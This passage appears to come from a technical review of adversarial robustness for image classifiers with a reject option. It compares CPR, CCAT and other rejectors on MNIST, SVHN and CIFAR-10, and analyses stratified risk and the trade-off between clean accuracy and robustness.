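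The change reverses the ranking of the methods. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the best result that Chen and colleagues obtained with any method was 21.9%, with CPR on a TRADES network. CCAT scored 38.2% before the change, which would have put it first, but it scores 8.8% after it, which puts it last. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which uses CCAT as a baseline, still describes it as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs.

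Deep Neural Rejection, a method from 2020, did even worse when an attack took it into account. In *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (2024), its accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network was 96.1% under an attack that ignored the rejector and 0.00% under an adaptive attack. Multi-Shield, a new rejector, kept 20.2% accuracy on the same network. On another network, Multi-Shield kept 58.9% and Deep Neural Rejection about 50%, so the choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of rejector did.

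### The comparison by total robust loss

Chen and colleagues compared CPR with five other methods on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They used small networks, a LeNet (an early design for reading digits) on MNIST and a 20-layer ResNet on the other two. Each method could reject about 1% of correctly classified validation images on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They trained and tested everything once, with fixed random seeds.

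They attacked each network at the budget used in training and at a larger one. The table gives the total robust loss under a step at α = 0.05, which equals the stratified risk at that α.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, confidence | 0.085 | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.882 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.472 | 0.874 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
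| CCAT | 0.926 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Extra reject class | 0.135 | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.903 | 0.533 | 0.905 |
| Rectified rejection | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.885 | 0.513 | 0.887 |
| PGD training, CPR | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.442 | 0.853 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.042 | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.813 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

CPR has the lowest loss in every column. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the TRADES network has a loss of 0.429 with CPR and 0.500 with a confidence threshold, a difference of 71 failures per 1,000 images. This difference is about three times the sampling error expected if the two methods had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, and the real uncertainty is probably smaller because they were tested on the same images. Nobody knows how much the losses would change if the networks were trained again, but CPR's advantage appears with both training methods and on all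 three datasets.

The results for rectified rejection (0.513) and the confidence threshold on TRADES (0.500) are too close to rank the two methods. The method with an extra reject class has the same loss under every rejection loss that Chen and colleagues tried, which suggests that the network almost never rejects inputs. They trained it with PGD instead of the provable bounds that its designers used, so this is a weak test of the original method.

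CCAT's loss of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 is almost entirely due to rejections of tiny perturbations. At α = 0 its loss was 0.723, and an inner radius of 0.4/255 was enough to make every image fail. An adversary who has to submit an ordinary image file can't make a change that small, but a change of one full step (1/255) would probably be just as effective. CCAT fails in the same way on MNIST, where it rejects a perturbation within 0.02 for 99.3% of the images.

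For the other methods, α = 0.05 hardly tests the inner radius. Their losses on CIFAR-10 change by at most 0.001 between α = 0 and α = 0.05, so the table mostly compares how well they avoid accepting inputs they misclassify.

### The larger budgets and the 7.3% reduction

The most dramatic result is on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, where every method except CPR and CCAT fails on all 1,000 images. This probably depends a lot on the numbers chosen. CPR's consistency radius on MNIST is 0.1, so at a budget of 0.4 the base network only needs to resist perturbations of 0.3, the size it was trained to resist. At a budget of 0.5, it would have to resist perturbations of 0.4. The network without CPR fails on every image at that size, so CPR would probably fail on most images too.

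On CIFAR-10, CPR's radius is only 1.4/255, and doubling the budget leaves the base network far outside the range it was trained for. CPR still has the lowest loss at 16/255, but 78% of the images fail.

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that CPR reduces the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%. This relative reduction comes from the squared ramp at 16/255, where the best alternative has a loss of 0.849 and CPR has 0.787. The difference of 0.062 is 7.3% of 0.849. At 8/255, the smallest reduction in their main results is 12.8%.

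The "at least" applies only to the rejection losses in the main results. An appendix adds the linear ramp, under which CPR reduces the loss at 16/255 by 5.8%, from 0.849 to 0.800, which is less than the stated minimum.

### Where other rejectors beat CPR

On MNIST at the trained budget of 0.3, CPR loses to a simple confidence threshold under three of the four ramp losses.

| Ramp exponent t | PGD training, CPR | TRADES, CPR | PGD training, confidence | TRADES, confidence | Rectified rejection |
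|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.117 | 0.095 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.095 |

Under the linear ramp, CPR's loss is about three times that of the confidence threshold on TRADES. With t = 2, CPR still does worse than every other method in the table, and with t = 3 it does worse only than the threshold on TRADES. Chen and colleagues call t = 2 the only exception to CPR's lead. This is true of their main results, but the appendix results for the linear ramp and t = 3 are also exceptions.

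The base networks already resist most perturbations within this budget, so many of CPR's rejections don't prevent a mistake. A developer whose network is very robust at the required budget should compare CPR with a plain threshold before committing to its extra computation.

### Attacks designed by the defenders

CPR's designers also designed the attacks used to test it. This is normal in the field, but such tests have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences whose designers had run their own adaptive evaluations, and broke all thirteen with better attacks. A general-purpose attack such as AutoAttack can't replace a tailored one. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that the tailored attacks broke completely.

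A more recent example involves detectors of adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an adversary places in a scene. *SpaNN* (2025) describes an attack designed to evade one such detector. The attack also lowered the detection rates of two older detectors, Jedi and Themis, well below what their designers had reported under adaptive attack, even though it was not tuned against them.

As precautions, Chen and colleagues wrote the objectives for all methods on the same principles and published their code. They also used three inner and three outer attacks on CPR, and one inner and two outer attacks on each of the other methods, which should favour the competitors. But more attacks don't necessarily make a stronger test. PGD can optimise a confidence threshold's smooth objective directly, while the attacks through CPR's search rely on approximate gradients. The same effort may therefore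 find a larger share of the accepted mistakes for a confidence threshold than for CPR.

If CPR's search found every nearby boundary, the theory implies that CPR's accuracy at α = 0 would be at least the base network's accuracy at 6.6/255. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 84.8% on clean images and 47.6% at 8/255, so linear interpolation gives about 54% at 6.6/255. CPR's measured accuracy of 56.7% is close to this, which is plausible if the search works as intended. However, this rough check doesn't test whether an adversary can hide the boundary from the search.

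There is some evidence that an adversary can. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, attacked the same kind of rejector with a different objective. Four of the six authors also worked on CPR, so this isn't an independent evaluation, but the attack is new. It maximises

L(z, y) + λ · ‖z − q(z)‖,

where L is the usual classification loss and q(z) is the point within the consistency radius at which the two most probable classes are closest to a tie. If a decision boundary lies nearby, q(z) sits on it and the distance is short. If there is no boundary within the radius, q(z) tends to lie at the edge of the region, and the distance is as large as it can be. Maximising the distance therefore moves z out of the band that the rejector is supposed to catch.

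They tried this on an adversarially trained 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, with a consistency radius of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 59.2% under AutoAttack, 52.4% under PGD with the ordinary loss and 45.8% under PGD with the new objective. Chen and colleagues' full ensemble had lowered CPR's accuracy to only four points below a similar AutoAttack result. If the new objective lowered CPR's accuracy to 46%, its risk would be 0.54, higher than the confidence threshold's 0.50.

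The 45.8% needs confirmation, though, because Palumbo and colleagues' main comparison gives an accuracy of 63.4% for what appears to be the same model under the same attack. At 63.4% the rejector is a clear success, but at 45.8% it barely improves on the 44.8% they report for adversarial training without rejection. No outside group seems to have published an attack on CPR itself. Running this objective against Chen and colleagues' published models would be a good first test.

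### Rejectors under attack in 2026

Newer work tests other rejectors more carefully, but only for accepted mistakes. *Learning to Verify*, by Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far, attacks four common detection scores on ordinarily trained networks at 8/255, aiming each attack at the score being tested. The thresholds rejected about 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, 98% to 100% of the perturbed images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. The figure for plain confidence was 99.4%.

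Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose a separate verifier network and train it on attacks against itself. The verifier rejects an image if it assigns too low a probability to the class the classifier predicted. It let through 57% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10, 57% on SVHN and 51% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Without this training, it let through 99.8% on CIFAR-10. The trained verifier let through 96% under an l2 attack with a budget of 3.0, which wasn't used in its training.

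If the clean images that the system rejects or misclassifies also count, 57% corresponds to a stratified risk of roughly 0.6 at α = 0. This is worse than the 0.43 measured for CPR, although the networks and attacks differ. The verifier takes much less compute than CPR because it needs only one extra forward pass per image. The attack also targeted a single preset wrong class for each image, so an adversary that could choose any of the nine wrong classes would probably do better.

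*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, transfers detectors from one network to another and tests them with four attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. Each attack uses the same images and random starting points for every detector, so luck in the attack can't favour one detector over another. Chen and colleagues' comparison would benefit from the same control and from several training runs.

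Sournac and colleagues compared many adversarial training methods by how well the network's uncertainty separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. Several methods made the network more accurate under attack but worse at this separation, so the most robust network may not be the best base for a rejector. Their main comparison uses AutoAttack, which doesn't target the uncertainty score, and an attack that does could change how the methods rank.

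None of these tests measures how easily an adversary can force a rejection with a slight change. The missing inner attack would be simple to add to the two detector studies. The evaluator would drop the part of the objective that rewards a wrong class, reverse the part that rewards evading the detector, and limit the search to radius αε.

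## Measuring what rejection costs in accuracy

Making a classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. A reject option might reduce this loss, because the classifier no longer has to classify heavily perturbed inputs correctly. But a rejector also turns away some clean inputs that the base classifier would have classified correctly.

### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

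Bunzel compared 184 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images at the l∞ budget of 8/255, and 3.5 points less accurate at the l2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

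*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that some of this loss may be inevitable. In its constructed data, each input has a class y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

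Each weak feature alone barely predicts the class, but with η = 3/√d, the sign of their average gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. An adversary who may change every feature by 2η can move all the weak means from ηy to −ηy, which cuts this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on these data, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution.

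Zhang and colleagues give a starker example, in which the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct class switches every ε. A classifier that follows this pattern makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of the other class. A classifier that always answers +1 has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

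### Whether the data or the training is to blame

Real photographs may not resemble these examples. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l∞ distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair was 0.212 apart, or 54/255. An adversary with a budget of 8/255 can't bring two such images together, since each would have to move by 27/255.

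A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for data separated this widely. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. After a change of up to 8/255, an image is still within 8/255 of its own class and at least 46/255 from any other.

Nobody has a list of all possible images, so a developer can't build the classifier from this proof alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. They attribute the lost accuracy to current training methods, because robust networks were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

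Distance from other photographs also doesn't guarantee that a perturbed image still shows its original subject. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels, so some of the conflict may remain even on CIFAR-10.

A recent theorem also suggests that the conflict is small when the budget is small. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most robust two-class classifier with the most accurate one, placing no limit on the shape of the decision boundary. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the most accurate one is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners.

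Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for simple classifiers, including one by Nakkiran, who proposed that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than accuracy. They describe the example by Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but the main theorem in that paper covers every classifier. The two theorems are still compatible because Tsipras and colleagues fix a budget large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's, while Morris and colleagues describe what happens as the budget shrinks.

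The guarantee by Morris and colleagues for learning such a boundary from finite data needs roughly (1/ε)^(Cd) samples, where d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ignoring constants, this number has about 7,000 to 14,000 digits, depending on C. The guarantee covers the worst case, and real networks learn from far fewer samples, but limited data could easily cause a conflict that the distribution doesn't require.

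Extra training images can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The robust self-training method in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary network to label additional images, then trains a robust network to match those labels and keep its output stable under attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says such methods improve the achievable combinations of accuracy and robustness, but still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. On CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that the trade-off comes mainly from the data and training methods.

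### Where rejection can and cannot help

A reject option does not help when the adversary can make one class look exactly like another. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, the adversary can reverse the weak features of a class +1 input whose strong feature is correct. The result has the same distribution as a clean class −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the clean input correctly therefore misclassifies the attacked one, and a classifier that rejects the attacked input also rejects the clean one.

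The theorem therefore holds even if rejecting perturbed inputs carries no penalty. If a selective classifier answers 99% of clean inputs correctly, an adversary can still make it accept mistakes on at least 81% of inputs. The example by Zhang and colleagues also holds without a penalty. The adversary can move any input x in the first interval to x + ε, where the correct class is different. If the classifier answers correctly at x + ε, it accepts a mistake on x, and if it doesn't, it fails on the clean input at x + ε, so at least half the inputs fail at every α.

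Rejection can help when the classes are further apart. An always-answering classifier can be perfectly robust only if inputs of different classes are at least about 2ε apart, while a selective classifier needs them to be only about (1 + α)ε apart. The closest pair of MNIST training images from different classes is 0.737 apart. At a budget of 0.4, no always-answering classifier can be right about every perturbation of both images, because the point halfway between them is within 0.4 of both. At α = 0.2, a selective classifier needs a separation of only 0.48.

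CIFAR-10 images from different classes are more than three times as far apart as they need to be for a classifier that never rejects to be robust at 8/255, so a reject option mostly makes up for robustness that training has failed to achieve.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, and half the inputs belong to class +1 and half to class −1. Both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, and their means are 1 and −1 respectively. The base classifier outputs +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, and the budget is ε = 0.5.

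Because the two classes mirror each other, we only need to consider class +1. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The base classifier is right when x is above 0, which happens with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%. The adversary can cause a mistake when x is below 0.5, which happens with probability Φ(−1) = 15.9%.

Now let the classifier reject whenever |x| is at most 0.25. It answers a clean input correctly only if x is above 0.25, so correct answers fall to Φ(1.5) = 93.3%. To get a mistake accepted, the adversary has to push x below −0.25, which is possible only if x starts below 0.25. To force a rejection within the inner radius, it needs x to start at or below 0.25 + 0.5α. This second condition covers all the inputs in the first, so the stratified risk is

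R(α) = Φ( (0.25 + 0.5α − 1)/0.5 ) = Φ(α − 1.5).

The table also includes a narrower band, which rejects when |x| is at most 0.2.

| | Never rejects | Rejects up to 0.2 | Rejects up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs answered correctly | 97.7% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| Risk at α = 0 | 15.9% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Risk at α = 0.2 | 15.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Risk at α = 0.5 | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Risk at α = 1 | 15.9% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
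| Total loss, linear ramp | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.168 |

At α = 0, the wider band lowers the share of correct clean answers by 4.4 points and the risk by 9.2 points. The risk falls more because the classifier loses correct answers on inputs between 0 and 0.25 but replaces mistakes with rejections on inputs between 0.25 and 0.5, where the class has more of its probability.

The narrower band better suits a user who needs answers after small perturbations. At α = 0.2, it has a lower risk than the wider band and gives more correct answers on clean inputs. Under the linear ramp, it also beats never rejecting, while the wider band does slightly worse than never rejecting. At α = 1, both bands do much worse than never rejecting.

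In this example, rejection creates the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Among classifiers with a single boundary and no reject option, a boundary at 0 maximizes both clean and robust accuracy.

### A trade-off for every abstain region

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that a trade-off of this kind doesn't depend on where the classifier rejects. They work with two classes and define the nominal error as the share of clean inputs that the classifier misclassifies or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of perturbed inputs that it accepts and misclassifies, so rejecting a perturbed input doesn't count as an error.

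They prove that enlarging the rejection region on both sides of a fixed decision boundary raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. The proof only needs to consider the added region, where clean inputs that were classified correctly are now rejected, and perturbed inputs that caused accepted mistakes no longer do. Both changes in error are strict as long as such inputs occur with positive probability.

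In this model, an attack is a fixed change in the input distribution, so the adversary doesn't respond when the rejection region grows. A stronger adversary would search for a new perturbation. Enlarging the region still can't increase the adversarial error, because any misclassified input that the classifier still accepts was already available to the adversary, but the error might stay the same instead of falling.

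The other assumptions matter more. Al Makdah and colleagues' claim that robustness "can only be improved at the expense of its nominal performance" holds only if the boundary is fixed and the rejection region grows while keeping every input it already rejected. Suppose the boundary in the one-dimensional example were at 0.3, with a rejected band of 0.25 on either side. Moving the boundary and its band to 0 would lower both errors from 10.1% to 6.7%. Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether tuning the boundary and the region together gives a better trade-off.

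They also derive a condition for the best rejection region around a fixed boundary when the inputs are single numbers. Extending the region slightly at any edge must prevent the same number of accepted mistakes for each correct clean answer lost. Otherwise, the developer could improve the region by extending it at the edge with the better rate and shrinking it elsewhere.

In the Gaussian example, the two edges of the band always have the same rate by symmetry. A very narrow band avoids about 4.5 accepted mistakes for each correct answer it gives up. This rate falls to one for one when the band reaches 0.25 on either side, and widening the band further avoids less than one mistake for each additional correct answer given up.

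Al Makdah and colleagues also tested four MNIST classifiers with perturbations of up to 0.3, rejecting any image whose confidence was below a threshold. For each classifier, raising the threshold increased the nominal error and reduced the adversarial error. One would expect this from the proof, although the theorem covers only two classes. Neither error includes a penalty for rejecting slightly perturbed images, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when α is above 0.

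### The same networks with and without CPR

Chen and colleagues report enough data to compare the same base network with and without CPR. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, CPR accepted 90.43% of clean images and classified 89.05% of those correctly. Multiplying these rates shows that it classified 80.5% of all clean images correctly, down from 84.8% without CPR. The table gives the same calculation for the other networks, at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

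| Network | Correct on clean, without CPR | Correct on clean, with CPR | Robust accuracy without CPR, any α | With CPR, α = 0 | With CPR, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 98.8% | 97.6% | 84.7% | 96.1% | at most 12.3% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 99.1% | 98.0% | 89.3% | 95.8% | at most 0.4% |
| SVHN, PGD | 92.6% | 88.8% | 45.1% | 55.8% | at most 42.6% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 92.2% | 88.7% | 52.0% | 62.0% | at most 51.0% |
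| CIFAR-10, PGD | 84.8% | 80.5% | 47.6% | 56.7% | at most 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.1% | 78.0% | 48.7% | 57.1% | at most 45.9% |

The figures at α = 1 are upper limits because each comes from the most successful inner attack alone. Running all the inner attacks together could only lower them.

At α = 0, CPR gains 9.1 points of robust accuracy on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network but loses 4.3 points of accuracy on clean images. At α = 1, it loses at least 3.2 points of robust accuracy. On the MNIST network trained with TRADES, robust accuracy at α = 1 falls from 89.3% to almost zero, because an adversary who can use the whole budget can get nearly every image rejected or misclassified.

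The boundary-band theory explains the difference between the datasets. At α = 1, an image passes only if the base network's prediction stays correct for all perturbations up to the budget plus the consistency radius. On MNIST this sum is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, where the base network's robust accuracy is 0%. On CIFAR-10 the sum is only 9.4/255. Interpolating between the network's accuracies at 8/255 and 16/255 gives about 41%, close to the measured limit of 44.4%.

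Chen and colleagues write that CPR always improves on the base network if large perturbations may be rejected. That depends on whether those rejections add to the loss. The linear ramp assigns a small loss to rejecting a large perturbation, and under it CPR has a total robust loss of 0.292 on the TRADES-trained MNIST network, against 0.107 for never rejecting. That ranking isn't certain, because there are no measurements between α = 0.5 and α = 1 and CPR's true loss could be as low as about 0.06. On CIFAR-10, CPR lowers the linear-ramp loss of the TRADES network from 0.513 to 0.457.

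Other CIFAR-10 networks may have a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a WideResNet-28-10 that classifies 94.2% of clean images correctly, 82.6% after perturbations of up to 2/255, 69.4% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. An exact band of 2/255 would reduce its correct clean answers by 11.6 points. The band would guarantee a robust accuracy at α = 0 of about 58.8%, the network's interpolated accuracy at 6/255, which is a gain of 10.6 points. Many images lie close to this network's decision boundary, so a band rejects many of them even without an attack.

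### Why accuracy on accepted inputs misleads

Without rejection, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 84.8% of clean images correctly. With CPR, its accuracy rises to 89.05% on the clean images it accepts, but the share of all clean images it classifies correctly falls to 80.5%. CPR rejects about 96 of every 1,000 clean images, of which the base network would have classified about 43 correctly and 53 incorrectly.

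If the loss for rejecting a clean input is less than about 0.55 (53/96) of the loss for a mistake, CPR reduces the total loss even without an attack.

The data of Tsipras and colleagues provide an extreme case. Suppose a selective classifier answers only when the strong feature and the average of the weak features agree. With p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, it is right on 99.99% of the clean inputs it accepts, compared with 95% for a classifier that always follows the strong feature. But it answers only 94.9% of all clean inputs correctly, slightly fewer than the simpler classifier. At α = 0.5 and a budget of 2η, its stratified risk is 52.5%, compared with 5% for the simpler classifier, because the adversary can make the weak features disagree with the strong one.

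The adversary also influences which images the classifier accepts, and therefore which ones count toward accuracy on accepted images. Suppose it perturbs 1,000 images, and the classifier rejects 900 of them and labels 95 of the other 100 correctly. Accuracy on accepted images is 95%, but the classifier has labeled only 9.5% of all the images correctly.

Chen and colleagues also combine accuracy on accepted clean images with the share accepted, using the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low. Adding CPR to the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network lowers this mean from 91.8% to 89.7%. The harmonic mean at least reveals a loss, but multiplying the two numbers is simpler and gives the share of clean images that the system answers correctly, which a user can interpret.

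### A fair comparison

Two rejectors should be compared for robustness only when they reject the same number of correctly classified clean images. Chen and colleagues set the same limit on these rejections for every method using validation images, but the rates still differed on the CIFAR-10 test images. With the PGD-trained network, a confidence threshold rejected 7.1% of the images that the network classified correctly, and CPR rejected 5.1%. A larger validation set would help, as would testing each method at several thresholds and plotting robust accuracy against correct answers on clean images.

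The same plot should include the base network without rejection and never-rejecting networks with other training settings. A developer willing to give up 4.3 points of clean accuracy could use stronger adversarial training instead of rejection. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on stability in TRADES from 1 to 6, clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points and accuracy under attack rose by 7.5. The gain per point of clean accuracy lost is about the same as CPR's on CIFAR-10, and it applies at every α because the network never rejects.

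The networks and attacks differ, so we can't conclude from the similar rates that the two approaches are equally good. Within Chen and colleagues' experiments, CPR looks better. The PGD-trained network with CPR correctly answers 1.6 percentage points fewer of the clean images than the TRADES network without CPR, but its robust accuracy at α = 0 is 8.0 points higher. However, they tried only one TRADES setting per dataset, and a proper comparison would vary it.

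Changes in training can sometimes raise clean accuracy without lowering accuracy on perturbed images. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, showing the network clean images more often raised the WideResNet's clean accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points. The same change raised both accuracies for a ResNet-18.

Bunzel argues that every evaluation of a robust network should also include an ordinarily trained one. This matters for selective classifiers because adversarial training has already reduced accuracy before rejection reduces it further. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smallest loss of clean accuracy that Bunzel found, relative to the best undefended network, was 4.3 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Such a combination is another way to reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness,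 so a reject option should be compared with it.

Finally, the comparison should cover the whole curve. For an exact band, the theory guarantees no increase in risk over the base network only up to α = 1 − δ, where δ is the band's width as a fraction of the budget. For CPR's settings, this limit is about 0.67 on MNIST (a distance of 0.2) and 0.82 on CIFAR-10 (a distance of 6.6/255). Testing whether CPR still beats its base network beyond those distances requires inner attacks at several values of α.
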